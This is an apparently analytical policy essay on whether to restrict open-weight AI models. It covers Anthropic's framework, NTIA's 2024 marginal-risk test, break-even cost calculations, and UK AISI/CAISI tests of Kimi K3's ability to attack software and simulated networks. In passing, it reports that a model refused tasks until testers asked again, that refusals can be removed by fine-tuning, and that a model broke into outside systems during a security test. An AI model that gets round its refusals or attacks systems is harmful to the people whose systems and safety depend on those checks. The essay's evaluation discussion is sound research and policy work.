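Yandle remarked in 1983 that uniform rules have "a false ring of fairness". Anthropic's framework (2026), published in June, a month before Amodei's statement, shows how a single standard could work against open weights. It would let a government agency act when an evaluation finds that a developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed laboratory can count its filters, monitoring and power to ban customers, while an open-weight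 developer can count only the protections that remain in the weights after release. The same model could therefore pass if its developer sold access to it and fail if the developer published it.

That result is fair if the published copy is more dangerous. The objection is stronger against rules that prescribe a method. An open model would fail a requirement to monitor users or withdraw models, for example, even if it could do nothing dangerous. The scrubber rule made the same mistake. Most of Anthropic's framework avoids this mistake by measuring the risk that remains, but one of its penalties does not. In extreme cases, the agency could order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which is impossible once the weights are published. The framework does not discuss open release, so it offers no alternative.

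Evaluators would also need better tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none. The paper found that existing practices largely suit closed models. Such tests can also be too lenient if the evaluator never tries to remove a model's refusals.

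One reply to the charge of bias is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Amodei said in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, Kahn reports. Mishcon de Reya calls exemptions based on capability the right structure but does not want AI laboratories to set the thresholds alone. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions in existing state laws free them from the burden of compliance.

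AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that thresholds expose a developer of open models to uncertain liability for what strangers do with its models as soon as they are good enough to compete with the best closed ones. That is also when a free model does most to hold prices down. Still, the article would accept requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release and share the findings with a government institute.

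Exemptions also weaken protection against dangerous models. A start-up that found a cheap way to train one would fall outside Anthropic's June thresholds, although Amodei's July statement called for tests of "all sufficiently capable models". The framework acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests moving to a capability-based threshold. That would cover the start-up, but it would also impose the compliance costs the exemption was meant to spare it.

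Developers might avoid this trade-off if they could build safety into the weights. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tried training a model so that knowledge of subjects such as advanced virology and cyberattacks sits in separate modules. The developer removes those modules before release and leaves the rest intact. AE Studio reports in a press release that one model trained this way matched several models trained separately from scratch. An open model without the dangerous modules could pass a safety test with no monitoring, but someone with the right scientific papers might be able to train the knowledge back in.

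Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes similar research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones. The company publishes open-weight models but accepts that they carry real misuse risks and that release is irreversible. It favours releasing models in stages while defenders prepare. Because the company has a commercial interest in openness, these admissions carry more weight than they would from a closed laboratory.

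A review can also be biased in favour of open models. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the successor from the same tests just because its weights will be public.

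MacCarthy would ban models that fail. He answers the objection that users will strip out the safeguards anyway by saying that people can also defeat closed models' safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but a closed laboratory has a chance of noticing and cutting them off. He is more convincing on enforcement, where he points out that most people get open models from Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach those companies. MacCarthy's ban would inconvenience an amateur far more than a ban on business use, which is Amodei's example. It would not stop a determined group from getting a copy abroad, so MacCarthy wants cooperation with China.

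### How much risk a limit must remove

A hypothetical example shows how the size of the danger and the reach of the rule combine. Suppose that a limit on open weights costs $5.8 billion a year. Users lose $5 billion in benefits, and the two sides spend $0.8 billion on lobbying, as in the first case of the lobbying contest above. The disaster that people fear would cause $1 trillion of damage. Let p be the probability per year that open weights add to this disaster, and f the fraction of that added risk that the limit removes. The limit pays if

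p × f × $1 trillion > $5.8 billion

If the limit removes all the added risk, f is 1 and the limit's benefits exceed its costs when p is above 0.58 percent, or about 1 in 170. If foreign developers keep publishing and four-fifths of the risk remains, f is 0.2 and p has to exceed 2.9 percent, or about 1 in 34. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger disaster.

| Damage feared | Break-even risk per year if the limit removes all of it | Break-even risk per year if the limit removes one-fifth |
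|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5.8% | 29% |
| $1 trillion | 0.58% | 2.9% |
| $10 trillion | 0.058% | 0.29% |

A limit with gaps may also cost less, because users who can switch to a foreign model lose less. If the lost benefits also fell by four-fifths, to $1 billion, the total cost would be $1.8 billion and the 2.9 percent would drop to 0.9 percent. By the time a legislator votes, the lobbyists have already spent their money, so only the lost benefits should count.

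Some people who take the danger very seriously still oppose limits. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that open models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use, that is $1 trillion of expected harm a year, and a limit that prevented even 1 percent of it would more than cover the $5.8 billion. But the post judges the benefits of such models to be larger, mainly because they reduce the later risk that humans lose control of AI. The $5 billion in the example excludes this benefit. Anyone who believes in it has to count its loss as a cost of the limit, and that loss could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

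The $5.8 billion correctly leaves out the extra profit of closed laboratories. If the limit lets them charge their remaining customers $3 billion more for the same service, that sum is a transfer, not a net loss. The loss to customers who buy nothing as a result belongs in the $5 billion. People may still find the transfer unfair, since it takes money from hospitals and start-ups and gives it to some of the most valuable companies in the world. A government could tax some of it back.

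Power is harder to redistribute. In the August exchange that Kahn describes, Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks thinks it is too powerful to centralise. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is expensive, and said that open models only partly relieve this, since they need computing too. A limit would remove that partial relief. If a few companies then gained lasting control of a technology on which governments and armies depend, the damage could be far greater than $5 billion a year in lost benefits. A legislator who fears this should demand that a limit remove correspondingly more risk.

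## The 2024 NTIA report and the evidence since on risk and competition

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a position between the two camps. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now, to watch for specific dangers, and to keep the option of restricting some future models. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 had required the study, for which NTIA held two public events and, by its own count, received 332 comments.

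The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and can, or could easily be modified to, do things that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model trained to refuse such requests still meets the definition. NTIA saw a weakness in the size threshold. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests, and people make abusive deepfakes with models far below the threshold.

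### The marginal risk test

NTIA did not ask whether open-weight models are dangerous. It asked how much danger, and how much benefit, publishing the weights adds. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with published weights than for closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
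3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that people can already download.

Suppose a new open-weight model explains how to make a toxin. The risk fails the first condition if a closed model explains it just as readily, the second if the explanation is on the first page of search results, and the third if last year's open model gave the same answer. NTIA included the third condition because a restriction works best on models that developers have not yet released.

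Under the third condition, each new model can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so the total increase in danger may be large after ten releases. NTIA partly anticipated this problem, warning that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

NTIA found too little evidence under this test to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was out, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released.

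### Three options and a grid

NTIA compared three policies: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose the second. The government should first collect evidence, through research and through audits that it could make compulsory where appropriate. It should then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights are published, similar to what Amodei asked for in 2026. But NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

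An appendix illustrates the last two steps with a grid for one danger, that AI helps more people make a weapon. The columns show the training a person would still need, from none to a specialised doctorate, and the rows show how hard the materials are to buy. Suppose someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with a model's help, using materials from a specialty supplier that the law does not restrict. The grid's recommendation is that the government consider restricting either certain classes of models or the materials. If the law already regulates the supplier heavily, the recommendation for the same person is to do nothing. If an average person could make the weapon despite heavy regulation of the supplier, the only remaining option is to restrict models.

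NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not as actual thresholds, but it differs from the rules that critics of the closed laboratories fear. Its restrictions on models cover access to closed models as well as open weights, so a closed laboratory could not count on gaining from them. In many cells, the government could regulate a chemical supplier instead of AI developers.

### What NTIA said about competition

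NTIA's chapter on competition starts from the point that training a leading AI model is very expensive and copying it is cheap, which favours a few large companies. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while $2.6 billion over six years had been requested for a proposed national research facility for academics.

NTIA expected open weights to help mainly the firms that build applications. A start-up can adapt a free model instead of training its own or paying for access, and an incumbent that sees the start-up as a threat cannot cut off its access to the model. NTIA thought open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact" competition among the developers of the most advanced models, because rivals would still lack computing power and other resources.

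The NTIA report added that open weights can entrench a dominant firm. A company that publishes a popular model may set the standard that everyone builds on, get free improvements from outside developers and sell licences later. A market with many products built on two or three companies' models can also look more competitive than it is. The report mentioned in one sentence that reliance on open models might reduce the incentive for expensive research, the argument Dean Ball made much more forcefully two years later.

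NTIA did not list protection of incumbents among the drawbacks of restricting weights, where the rent-seeking argument would matter most. Its list includes less transparency, slower research, talent and investment moving abroad, little effect if other countries keep publishing, and possible conflict with the First Amendment. NTIA did mention costs for smaller companies, but as a drawback of monitoring, the policy it recommended.

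NTIA's view of the market partly explains the omission. If open weights hardly affect competition between leading developers, restricting them would do little to protect those developers from one another. But closed laboratories also sell to firms that build applications, and NTIA thought open models gave those firms an alternative, which by its own reasoning a restriction would have taken away.

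### Tests of the added risk

In 2024 NTIA reported that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could already find on the Internet. It said this could change as models got better at multi-step reasoning or were trained on specialised data. It noted that making a pathogen takes laboratory skill and equipment, so better instructions may not remove the main obstacle.

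NTIA called the added risk of hacking unclear, but government testers have since measured it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test they gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

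The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If it is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a way in that was built deliberately. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it initial access.

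Kimi K3 clearly exceeds NTIA's third baseline, since it beat every earlier open-weight model tested. The first baseline, closed models, is harder to judge. The closed models are much better at hacking, but the testers had switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal who cannot get past a closed model's filters, the relevant comparison is between Kimi K3 and a more capable model that refuses to help.

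The test also partly addresses NTIA's warning about late evidence. The institutes published their results on July 23, four days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights. They could do this because Moonshot offered access through its own service first. But US officials had no power to stop a release in Beijing, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence.

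Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that by October another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could reduce this danger by shortening the delay, without restricting any model. NTIA had expected that measures of this kind would often be the most effective protection.

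These results provide little evidence about biological weapons. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, scientific knowledge and mathematics, but a model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide an amateur through laboratory work. NTIA's 2024 finding describes models that are now more than two years old, and a hacking score cannot confirm or replace it.

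### Removing an ability before release

A developer can make the first condition harder to meet by weakening a dangerous ability before it publishes a model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October 2026 it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to release. This matters to the rent-seeking dispute because a limit would exclude competitors like Moonshot, which took a precaution that US law did not require.

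The precaution's value depends on the method. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, then did them when testers asked again a few times. If a developer has removed the underlying knowledge, as AE Studio and Anthropic have tried to do, an attacker has to train it back in. NTIA suggested such methods in 2024, but said researchers did not know how well they worked compared with the protections on closed models.

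### The policymaking runway

NTIA's plan relies on a delay between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in an open-weight one, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway." During that time, the government can study the closed model, decide whether the capability is dangerous, and act before anyone can download it.

Suppose testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model on January 1. If confirming it takes one month and a new rule takes six more, the rule takes effect on August 1. If the runway before an open-weight model has the same ability is ten months, the government has three months to spare. If the runway is four months, the rule takes effect three months after the open-weight model arrives.

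Nathan Lambert based the estimate of a 3 to 5 month lag in his newsletter, Interconnects, on Kimi K3's launch results, before the weights were released. AISI measured the lag in hacking by giving models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated company network it matched a model almost seven months older. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

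| Who estimated it | When | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | General | 3–5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The measurements do not show the lag steadily narrowing. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and its later estimate for hacking is at the long end of AISI's range. The general estimates are also uncertain. For example, Epoch AI gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, which includes the 158.2 given to OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. FutureSearch cites a CAISI evaluation that put another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

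All these figures are backward-looking, as yaroslavvb (2026) explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody can tell from the 3.4-month gap when an open-weight model will reach that score. AISI makes the same point about two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The government needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match those jumps, but it can measure that only after they have caught up.

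### Prices

Meta told NTIA that open models guarantee a minimum level of competition. If so, a closed laboratory should struggle to charge much more for its model once an equally good free one exists. In its tests, AISI recorded what open and closed models of similar ability cost to run at their developers' advertised prices, so the two can be compared.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model of similar ability | Cost per task | Saving |
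|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 98% |

Both models in each pair solved these hacking tasks every time, so the savings may be smaller on harder work. Cheaper closed models might also have been able to do the job. In a broader comparison from July 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) found that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was roughly 90 percent cheaper. A limit would therefore raise a typical user's bill only slightly if it removed just the median model, but could multiply the bill if it removed DeepSeek's.

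The price differences also show that the floor has not fully worked. Anthropic was still charging $12.50 for tasks that a DeepSeek model did for 28 cents. Some customers may pay for reliability or support, or may not want a Chinese model. They may also be slow to switch, since the open-weight equivalents were only a few months old.

### A formal model of openness rules

Computer scientists have begun to model how openness rules affect AI firms. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study the reverse of a limit, a rule like the EU AI Act's that exempts open-source models from some obligations. In their game, a "generalist" firm has built a general model, and a "specialist" firm adapts it to a field such as medicine. The regulator announces how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption and the penalty for falling short.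 The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue, the generalist chooses how open to be, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

Openness, ω, runs from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). Let δ be the generalist's bargained share of revenue and c the cost of running the model. The specialist then improves the model's performance by

ω × (1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

Suppose the original model has a performance of 1, δ is one half and c is 0.01. If ω is 0.1, the specialist improves the model by about 3 percent. If ω is 0.8, the improvement is about 36 percent, because adapting the model is cheaper and the specialist keeps more of the revenue. (In the full game δ also changes with the rule.)

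The rule's effect depends on how good the original model is. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can make both firms better off, because the generalist gains more from the specialist's improvements than it loses by opening up. The rule moves income from the generalist to the specialist when the model is strong. If the penalty is too small for the standard, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and both firms lose without any gain in openness. If both the penalty and the standard are too high, the generalist withdraws the model.

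A limit on open weights would cap ω, whereas the EU's rule encourages a higher value. The formula then gives one drawback of the limit, the loss of improvements that specialists would have made. It cannot show that incumbents would profit, because the game has only one developer of general models, which has no rivals for a limit to remove. Qiu and colleagues leave competition with a closed incumbent to future work and do not include safety risks. Their model predicts that developers keep strong models closed, which fits OpenAI and Google but not Moonshot. Lambert argues that Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot needed to publish their models to win users, attention and feedback.

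### Whether NTIA's view of the market still holds

NTIA's forecast for application builders has held up well, since they can now get models close to the best closed ones at a much lower price, but its forecast for the most advanced models has not. NTIA had assumed that rivals without huge computing resources could not compete at that level. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second on one broad index of model quality and third on another. Lambert ranked Moonshot third among the world's developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google DeepMind. Moonshot had far less money than the American companies, and Lambert thinks one reason it could compete is that catching up costs less than inventing the next advance.

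NTIA was right that open weights would not remove the leaders' advantage. FutureSearch notes that no open-weight model has held first place outright on the broad indices. Most of the strong open-weight models also come from a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them, as Meta did with its best models.

A limit on open weights would therefore protect closed laboratories more in 2026 than NTIA had reason to expect in 2024, when it did not list this protection as a drawback. It might also prevent more harm, because the models that now compete with the leaders can carry out attacks that earlier open-weight models could not.
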